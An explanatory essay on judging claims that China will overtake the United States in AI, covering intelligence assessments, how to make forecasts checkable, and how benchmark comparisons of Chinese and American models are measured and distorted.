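# Judging claims that a rival country will overtake in AI, and what intelligence assessments of military AI can add

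## What has to be true for a rival to overtake

Claims that one country will overtake another in artificial intelligence (AI) are forecasts, and most current ones concern China and the United States. Some make the modest claim that Chinese companies will sell better models, or more of them. The strongest claim is that China will build artificial superintelligence (ASI) first and gain a military or political advantage that the United States cannot reverse. ASI means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Politicians, company executives and analysts make such claims, often citing official intelligence.

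A claim that a rival will overtake assumes that another country leads now. In the 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment*, a joint public report to Congress, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that the United States leads in AI innovation, including chip design, and that China is its most capable competitor.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragments more likely. Developers then train the model on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, human ratings, and problems in mathematics or programming whose solutions a computer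 can check.

The scarcest ingredient is usually compute, which is chiefly specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One high-end chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 475 years, while ten thousand would take under three weeks. These are round, illustrative numbers, and the largest training runs are bigger. The U.S. Intelligence Community also treats advanced chips as the foundation of the most advanced AI research, and notes that only a few regions can develop and make them.

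Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Data means text, code, images and, increasingly, the outputs of other models. Training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability is called distillation. Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, and they spread through published papers and staff who change employers. Because compute and these other inputs can partly replace one another, a country short of chips may still be able to compete.

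A country needs chips to run AI models as well as to train them. Developers have kept training larger models, but they have also made significant gains with techniques that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science. A country could therefore have an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it widely or get its best performance.

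### AGI, superintelligence and military AI

Today's frontier models beat most people at some tasks, such as competition mathematics, but still need people to direct and correct them on many longer projects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ on whether it must match an ordinary adult or a skilled professional, and some count only work that a person can do at a desk, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different events. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be more capable than AGI under any of these definitions.

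Military AI is a different kind of category because it includes any AI that armed forces use, regardless of how capable it is. In his 2026 *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency* to a House subcommittee, Lieutenant General James Adams said he expects AI to improve command and surveillance, electronic warfare, robotic systems and swarms, logistics, and equipment design.

Much military AI needs far less than a frontier model. A drone can recognise a vehicle in a camera image using a small program on a small chip. According to Adams, Russia has flown drones with limited AI for navigation and target detection in Ukraine since 2023. In the same statement, he describes Russia as lagging significantly in microelectronics. So a country can evidently use AI on the battlefield while trailing badly in the hardware that frontier models require.

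Frontier models can help train military ones, though. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. This gives American officials a reason to worry about who has access to those models. If anything, the researchers' use of American models is evidence against a Chinese lead at the frontier.

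### What an intelligence assessment is, and who writes it

An intelligence assessment is a government agency's judgement about a foreign matter, based on secret and open sources. For example, analysts might use a satellite photograph of a new data centre, which is raw intelligence, to assess that the centre probably serves the Chinese armed forces. American law requires somebody in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, to be responsible for the quality of finished assessments. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, they must be timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources.

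The Annual Threat Assessment is the broadest of the public documents. A provision next to the U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* section requires the Director to send Congress a report on worldwide threats every year. The National Intelligence Council, which works for the Director, prepares it with all the intelligence agencies, of which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts 18. The 2026 edition covers threats "primarily during the next year" and uses information up to 14 March 2026, so superintelligence in 2030 would fall outside its main window.

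The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Defense Department's agency for intelligence on foreign armed forces, gives its own view in statements such as Adams's. It also takes part in the joint assessment, so the two are not independent sources.

The U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, produces a yearly report on China that mainly covers the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party. The report contains policy as well as analysis. In the preface to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), officials credit President Trump with the strongest relations with Beijing in many years, and a page later they assess Chinese military power. The chapters on the PLA's capabilities and operations describe 2024, although the report came out in December 2025. That delay is tolerable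 for missiles but long for AI.

The *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which often appears alongside intelligence agencies. Congress directed the commission to "monitor, investigate, and report" on what trade with China means for national security, and its 12 members vote on the report's contents. The findings may well be right, but a speaker who introduces them as "US intelligence" misattributes them, because the commission is not an intelligence agency.

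An allied service's assessment would add weight to the American view if it reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, but not if it only repeated that view. *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, summarises the American document, so treating it as Ukrainian confirmation would count one judgement twice.

### The public version and the secret one

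On its website, the U.S. Intelligence Community describes the Annual Threat Assessment as an unclassified summary of its evaluation. The statute requires the report to be unclassified and permits a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director testifies in open session, and a closed hearing can follow immediately for whatever the Director could not disclose publicly. Adams likewise told his subcommittee that more detail was available at higher classifications. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2018* (2018) cites a law that requires the Pentagon's China report in both classified and unclassified forms, and NDTV's *China In Historic Military Buildup, US Increasingly Vulnerable* described the same practice for the latest edition.

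An unclassified summary of an intelligence assessment is easy to confuse with a declassified assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists one of each on the origins of COVID-19, both from 2021. Officials write the summary for release. A declassified assessment tends to show more of the reasoning, because it began as a secret document that officials later cleared for release, usually with parts removed.

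Most of what intelligence agencies leave out of a public assessment is evidence, including which intercept or informant they relied on and how good it was. They may also leave out a judgement that would give a source away. The withheld material is not necessarily more alarming than what they publish, and could as easily be their doubts. A politician who says the classified version would settle the matter may be telling the truth, but listeners can only weigh that claim as they would any other testimony they cannot check.

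Journalists then retell the public version. The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is stronger than the agencies' own text. The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century, which gives the headline some basis, but they don't call it a "top global threat". They list their top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction, and discuss AI in a short section later on.

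### The five steps

Suppose someone claims that China will build superintelligence first and dominate afterwards. Five things have to be true.

1. China intends it. Its government, or a company that its government backs or tolerates, has to be aiming at superintelligence and not merely at useful AI for factories and offices. Nobody should take this for granted. In the podcast episode Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass and his guests Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss why the two countries have gone about AI differently.

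2. China has the means, which is to say enough chips, electricity, data, skill and money for this particular goal. The U.S. Intelligence Community mentions China's talent pool, datasets and government funding, but as the engine of AI adoption at scale. Adoption is the spread of AI through an economy, and a country can do very well at it with models that are some way behind the best.

3. China closes the gap. The useful measure is the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the follower reaching the same level. A follower six months behind who advances exactly as fast as the leader stays six months behind for ever, however impressive each new model looks. If the follower advances 25% faster, it gains a quarter of a month every month and draws level after two years.

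4. China reaches superintelligence first. Parity on today's models would not settle this, because the leader might pull away again, or both might get stuck well short. It is also possible to arrive first from behind, through a discovery that the leader misses.

5. China turns it into lasting military or political advantage. Between a capable model and a stronger army lie factories, weapons and trained units. Adams expects recent advances in AI for robots to enter military systems over the next ten years, which gives an idea of the usual pace. People who make the strong claim reply that a superintelligence would itself shorten such delays. Sceptics answer that the other side might have its own within months, and would still have nuclear weapons in the meantime.

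The whole claim cannot be more probable than its least probable step, and it is normally less probable. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all five would be about 33%. But anyone can make a forecast look absurd by splitting it into enough steps and ignoring other ways to reach the same outcome. A spy who copied a finished American model would spare China much of the work in the middle of the list. Weaker claims also need fewer steps. For example, Chinese drones could sink American ships even if nobody came near superintelligence.

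People often offer evidence for one step as if it were evidence for another. The agencies' sentence that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" is a statement about intent. Shortening it to "US intelligence expects China to lead in AI by 2030" turns it into a forecast that China will close the gap. Another retelling can replace "AI" with "superintelligence", so that the agencies appear to have predicted who will reach superintelligence first. The original sentence contains neither forecast. It does not even establish the intent that the strong claim needs, since a government that aims at AI leadership may mean market share.

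### Two ways to be wrong

A reader who has to act on such a claim can err by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a true warning. The agencies address both errors in the foreword to their 2026 assessment. They urge caution about treating every problem in the world as a direct threat, then warn against underrating the threats that do affect American freedom and interests.

With the same evidence, reducing false alarms means accepting a greater risk of missing a real overtaking. Someone who wants proof of every step will rarely raise a false alarm, but proof that China had reached superintelligence first would come too late for a warning to be useful. Treating every good Chinese model as the start of an overtaking would avoid missing a real one, but most of the warnings would be wrong. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Without it, how much evidence to require before giving a warning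 depends on how much harm each error would do.

An analyst who gives China a one-in-five chance of overtaking also sees a four-in-five chance that it won't, so the forecast is not necessarily a false alarm if China fails to overtake. It becomes a false alarm when the public is told that China will overtake.

A sceptic with good reasons to doubt that any country could turn superintelligence into permanent dominance may reject the whole claim for that reason, and so fail to notice that the rival's lag is shrinking.

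## Restating the claim so that it can be checked

Few people who warn about China spell out all five steps. Most say something like "China will win the AI race" and leave listeners to fill in the rest, so two people can agree with that sentence and expect quite different things to happen. Before weighing any evidence, a reader has to find the speaker's exact words and work out what kind of claim they make.

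### What people have claimed since 2017

Some of the best-known claims are forecasts. In the autumn of 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a Washington conference that he assumed the American lead would last another five years while China caught up fast. "So, in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly," he said, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence dictating the pace as China races for military edge* (2017). Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress, which warned in 2021 that China could pass the United States within a decade if trends did not change. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said China was going to win the AI race. He soon restated his view, saying that China was just behind and America had to win, which replaced the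 forecast with a claim about the present and a call to action.

In November 2017, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that China had become "a true peer" that "may have the capability to overtake the United States in AI". Her sentence combines a claim about 2017, which somebody could have tested then, with a forecast so hedged that almost nothing could refute it. Kania acknowledged that much of her research was speculative, but people who quote her sentence rarely mention this.

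Other claims are conditional warnings. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which leaves open who that will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this line as the essence of the case for racing.

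People can easily mistake a warning for a measurement, as three remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent show. In May 2026 he said of China, "they are trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). All three remarks can be true together, even if China did not surge over the summer, because a very bad outcome can also be unlikely. Bessent's warning contains no estimate of how likely a Chinese win is.

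Reports of an aim describe what a government or company wants. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, says that "China is seeking to evade US export controls to gain the most advanced semiconductors". Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, quotes the sentence in English. A country that tries to get around controls on American chips presumably finds its own chips inadequate. The commission thinks so too, and considers the gap in computing power still significant, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

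The weight of a claim about China's aims depends on who makes it. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He isn't a government spokesman, and China wouldn't need to lead in AI to stop other countries from dominating it. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describe the release of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as "a deliberate PRC [People's Republic of China] strategy to expand global dependence". This is a Chinese motive as described by American politicians. Ngor Luong, on the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, is more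 cautious and treats it as unsettled whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips (Luong, 2026, in *Two Loops*).

Checking a call to action means checking the claims it rests on, because the call itself is neither true nor false. In November 2024 the same commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the top recommendation of 32. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

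Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list four assumptions behind calls to race for AGI. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. The third is that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some other country is already racing or likely to start. The fourth is disputed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan (2026) was describing policymakers, though, and a Chinese company could have other plans.

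### Four questions to put to a claim

Checking a claim that a country will pull ahead in AI requires knowing what it will be ahead in, by when, compared with whom, and how the lead will be measured. Of the claims above, only Schmidt's and the 2021 commission's include a date, and none includes a measure.

"Ahead in what" is hardest to answer when a claim uses the word "win". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a defined end state, and that nobody talks of a GDP race because GDP has none. They treat a decisive strategic advantage as the finishing line. Someone with no finishing line in mind can only mean that China will lead at some moment, and the lead might change hands a month later.

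A prediction that a rival will overtake can't be proved wrong if it has no date. The headline of a business commentary from the start of December, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), implies that America leads but doesn't give a date by which it might lose that lead. Someone could defend the word "threatens" in 2027 or 2035, whatever had happened by then.

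It is often less clear than it seems which countries are being compared. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with a "G7+" group of countries and find that group dominant in semiconductors. The United States may not hold such a lead on its own, and the lead could weaken if the allies fell out.

It is not always clear which country a model belongs to. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Conversely, the House Homeland Security Committee argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Counting models by the developer's headquarters gives a clear answer in both cases, but it may not be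 the answer that someone worried about dependence needs.

Observers comparing American and Chinese AI in 2026 have reached different verdicts. In March Luong judged the top American models "a step ahead" on key benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Bessent said in May that China trailed substantially. Goujon and her co-authors found parity in August. DIGITIMES's *Stanford AI report*, a trade-press summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, describes Chinese and American models taking turns at the top of the rankings. Some of these judgements were made months apart, and new models came out in between, but the choice of measure can produce disagreement by itself. Luong reports that in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens, the fragments of text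 that models process, about a quarter of GPT-5.2's price of $4.81.

### The contests inside the "AI race"

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* distinguishes between contests that are grouped together as "the AI race". There are at least five, and the same country need not lead in all of them.

Rankings measure the contest for the best model. The United States is either slightly ahead or level in that contest, depending on whose 2026 verdict one accepts.

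Translation makes the contest for superintelligence harder to follow. Luong explains that in Chinese documents, the term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI, without equating it to human intelligence. Officials who use the term may be thinking of factory productivity, so an English reader who sees "AGI" could mistake an industrial plan for an attempt to build a superhuman machine.

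Beijing's "AI+" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption across the economy. Luong argues that cheap open models let Chinese manufacturers put AI into factories and robots, that the factories generate specialised data, and that the data improve later models. American export controls restrict chips for training, so they do little to interrupt this loop. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and she writes only that the data "may" compound into an advantage. Adoption also consists of smaller contests with different leaders. Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in connected devices and ahead in energy, while the G7+ group dominates cloud infrastructure and digital applications and services.

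China's case looks strongest in exports of open models. According to Luong, by March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, making Qwen the largest family there. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens American users requested there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Price explains much of this, since American models can cost up to 30 times more per token.

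The last contest is over fielded military systems, and it is the easiest to confuse with the others. The Chinese armed forces want Nvidia's chips, which is evidence about their inputs but doesn't establish how many units have working AI weapons or whether those weapons are better than American ones.

People disagree about how much it matters to separate the contests. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years, and expect it to be decisive, think the other four contests matter little by comparison. But if superintelligence comes slowly or brings no lasting dominance, a country that sells its models worldwide and automates its factories may have gained most of the advantage AI offers. Luong's loop also suggests that the contests reinforce one another, so a lead in adoption today could produce a better model later. That is a reason to forecast them together, but each still needs its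 own test.

### Turning "China will win the AI race" into three statements

Someone who believes the slogan could mean any of the following.

1. On 31 December 2027, the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a developer with its headquarters in China. The index combines results from 39 benchmarks, and the research organisation Epoch AI publishes it. A tie counts as no. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the statement lapses.

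2. In August 2027, Chinese open-weight models receive more than half of the tokens that American users request through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's own figures decide, and American adaptations of Chinese models count as Chinese.

3. By 31 December 2030, a Chinese developer has built superintelligence, and no American developer did so earlier. Five judges, whom both sides accept in advance, decide from a written list of intellectual tasks on which the system has to beat the best people. Four of the five have to agree. They may use evidence that emerges up to the end of 2032, because the developer might keep the system secret. If nobody has built superintelligence, the answer is no.

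The OpenRouter statement may already be close to true. If most of the 60% went to Chinese models, their share in August 2026 was between 30% and 60%. This figure is an imperfect measure of American dependence. It leaves out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, which is why the House report warns that such data could "drastically understate" the use of these models. It may also overstate dependence, because customers of a service for switching between models probably shop around more than most.

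The Epoch statement has a clear rule, but a trivial lead, such as one point for a week, could satisfy it. Anyone who wants a stricter test can require the lead to last six months. The statement also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory would get no credit for its best system if it kept that system in-house.

The weak point in checking a claim about superintelligence is the judging. Honest judges could disagree about whether a system beats the best people at, say, diplomacy, so the list of tasks has to define beforehand what would count. The wording of the deadline also matters, because the chance that something happens *by* a date cannot fall as the date moves later, while the chance that China leads *on* a date can. A forecaster who gives the same probability that something happens by 2030 and by 2040 therefore needs a reason to think it won't first happen between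 those years.

None of the three statements describes lasting dominance. A speaker who means to claim it has to add what China would be able to do and how long the United States would be unable to stop it.

### Scoring the forecast that has expired

Schmidt's five years ended in the autumn of 2022, when the two countries' best general-purpose models were not at the same level. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its competitor, Ernie Bot, the following March. Luong dates the dramatic narrowing of the gap to 2025. So Schmidt was right that the American lead would last five years but wrong that China would reach parity by then. If one accepts the Rhodium finding of parity in August 2026, he was right that China would catch up but about four years early.

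In facial recognition, however, China may have been level with the US before Schmidt's five years began. In November 2017 the Chinese start-up Yitu Tech won $25,000, the largest of three awards, in a contest run by a research arm of the US intelligence community, Reuters reported. Entrants had to identify as many passengers as possible on an aircraft boarding ramp. One contest is weak evidence about a whole country. But Schmidt didn't name a measure, so his critics and defenders can each choose the one that suits them.

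The word "possibly" also makes the claim hard to grade, because it could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If we count parity in 2022 as not having happened, a 30% forecast scores 0.09 and an 80% forecast scores 0.64.

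Kania's "may have the capability to overtake" has no date, so it can never miss a deadline. The 2021 commission's warning covers the decade to 2031, but it applied only if trends did not change. Washington has since restricted chip exports to China, so if China is still behind in 2031, the commission's defenders can cite those restrictions as the reason.

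## Measuring the gap between the countries' best models

Any forecast that China will overtake the United States in AI has to start from how far behind China is now. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, and some of the conflicting estimates were about the same model.

### Points and months

We can measure the gap between the countries' best models as the difference between their scores on the same date, or as the follower's lag in months. The lag equals the difference in scores divided by the number of points the frontier gains in a year, multiplied by 12. If the frontier gains 15 index points a year, a follower 5 points behind lags by 4 months.

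How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI found that they have gained 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. A 5-point gap is a little over 4 months at the faster rate and 10 months at the slower one.

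Looking up release dates avoids having to assume steady progress. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. Converting the gap in points to months gives nearly the same result. Kimi trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 157.7, by 6.1 points, or 5.3 months at 14 points a year. But three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the converted figure rose to 6.6 months. Kimi hadn't changed, and neither had the date on which an American model first matched it. A gap in points jumps whenever the leader releases a better model, while a lag counted from dates grows by a day every day until the follower releases one.

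Gaps given as percentages are hard to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index 2026. A small percentage can represent months of progress. Kimi K2.6 scored only 4.9% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, but the frontier took more than six months to advance that far. The percentage also depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 13% apart, with the same lag.

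The 3% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence announced on 5 October has a similar problem. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the analyst Robert Lea compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The Chinese model's score was about 3% lower, but it would be equally accurate to say that its shortfall from the maximum of 100 was about 14% larger. Lea's comparison over time is more informative. He put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. Even so, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

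### What the latest tests found

Epoch AI has made the most direct comparison of the two countries' models. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long it had been since the best American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier over the whole period was American.

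Those data end around December 2025, and Epoch AI's remark that no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 is out of date. Kimi K2.5 passed it by about one point in January 2026, nine months after o3 came out. The seven-month average also includes the long delays of the early years, so it doesn't measure the current gap.

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, also of Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight models lagged four months behind the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. This was the average of the daily lag from January to 28 May. Since index scores are estimates, they recalculated the index many times from random redraws of the test results, and judged that an open model had caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws.

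That rule is lenient, because a model that is probably worse than an older leader can still count as its equal. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. They also measured the gap as 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. Reports of a four-month lag and a seven-month lag may therefore describe the same results.

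In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI scores models with a method borrowed from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4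 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The next Chinese model that CAISI assessed did better. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), another government body, got similar results with its own tests. In its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. The shorter figures come from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including one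 where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has few of them. The study covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, produced the widest disagreement. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up in frontier AI and that the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the launch, the British and American institutes reported in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi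 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was well below the frontier. It reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It gained full control in none of the 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

Fedasiuk was right that few models scored higher on a broad index, and the institutes were right about hacking, although they called their tests preliminary. The "couple of weeks" in the chamber's headline looks too short even on the index that favours Kimi K3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a snapshot of that index dated 17 June, which already included Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 on 16 July, so it was at least four weeks behind.

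The same snapshot gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, which matched a GPT-5.4 score from 3.4 months earlier but was 9 points below Fable 5's. People can therefore play the gap down by quoting it in months or play it up by quoting it in points.

By late November the American lead looked larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. Seven weeks earlier Lea had found a gap of 3%. American companies had released stronger models in between, but most of the difference between the two results probably comes from the choice of test. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's own figure of nine months is a projection of what the gap could become if American companies stop Chinese ones from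 copying their models' outputs.

Scores from different versions of an index can't be compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November, lower than GLM-5.2's 51 in June and equal to the 47 that Luong reported for Kimi K2.5 in January, even though Chinese models improved over those ten months. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, including in the weeks before the November scores, and Chinese models fell a little further behind on the benchmarks it added.

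### What distorts the measurements

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to well-known tests or train it, deliberately or by accident, on the questions. There are at least three published estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models. CAISI calculated that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model was level with American ones about two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put it three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's own tests put the lag at eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

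The table gives part of CAISI's results, as the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics, public) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
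| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |

Secrecy isn't the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. It kept up mostly on tests that all three models nearly complete, and a test on which every model scores 96% can't show which is better. An average that includes many such tests makes a gap look smaller than it is.

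*How far behind are open models?*, from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public and private tests more broadly. It found the same trend in both, but public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that ratio holds, a four-month lag on public tests would really be nearly eight months, close to CAISI's number for DeepSeek. It would be a mistake to apply this correction to results from CAISI or AISI, which already include tests that developers haven't seen. American companies also tune their models to public tests, so tuning distorts the gap between the countries only to the extent that one country's companies do it more than the other's.

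Distillation may have a similar effect, because the copy can do well on the kinds of question put to the original model and worse on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Copying would produce strong results on the maker's tests and weak results on an outsider's, but so would putting little effort into hacking. Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny relying on distillation.

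How testers run the models can make the gap look larger or smaller. On mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The WeirdML researchers suspect that outside companies sometimes host Chinese models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided that by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce the developers' published scores on some tests. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it did not try special techniques to draw out their best performance.

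CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. That makes sense for measuring what each country's developers can build, but the public versions keep those safeguards, so a hacker who bought access might get less help from a better model than from a weaker one. Even careful tests give slightly different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome tasks in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

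Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ enormously between models. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, one attempt at the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Comparing the models at equal cost would therefore help the Chinese models on any task where repeated attempts make success more likely. It would help less where a model gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

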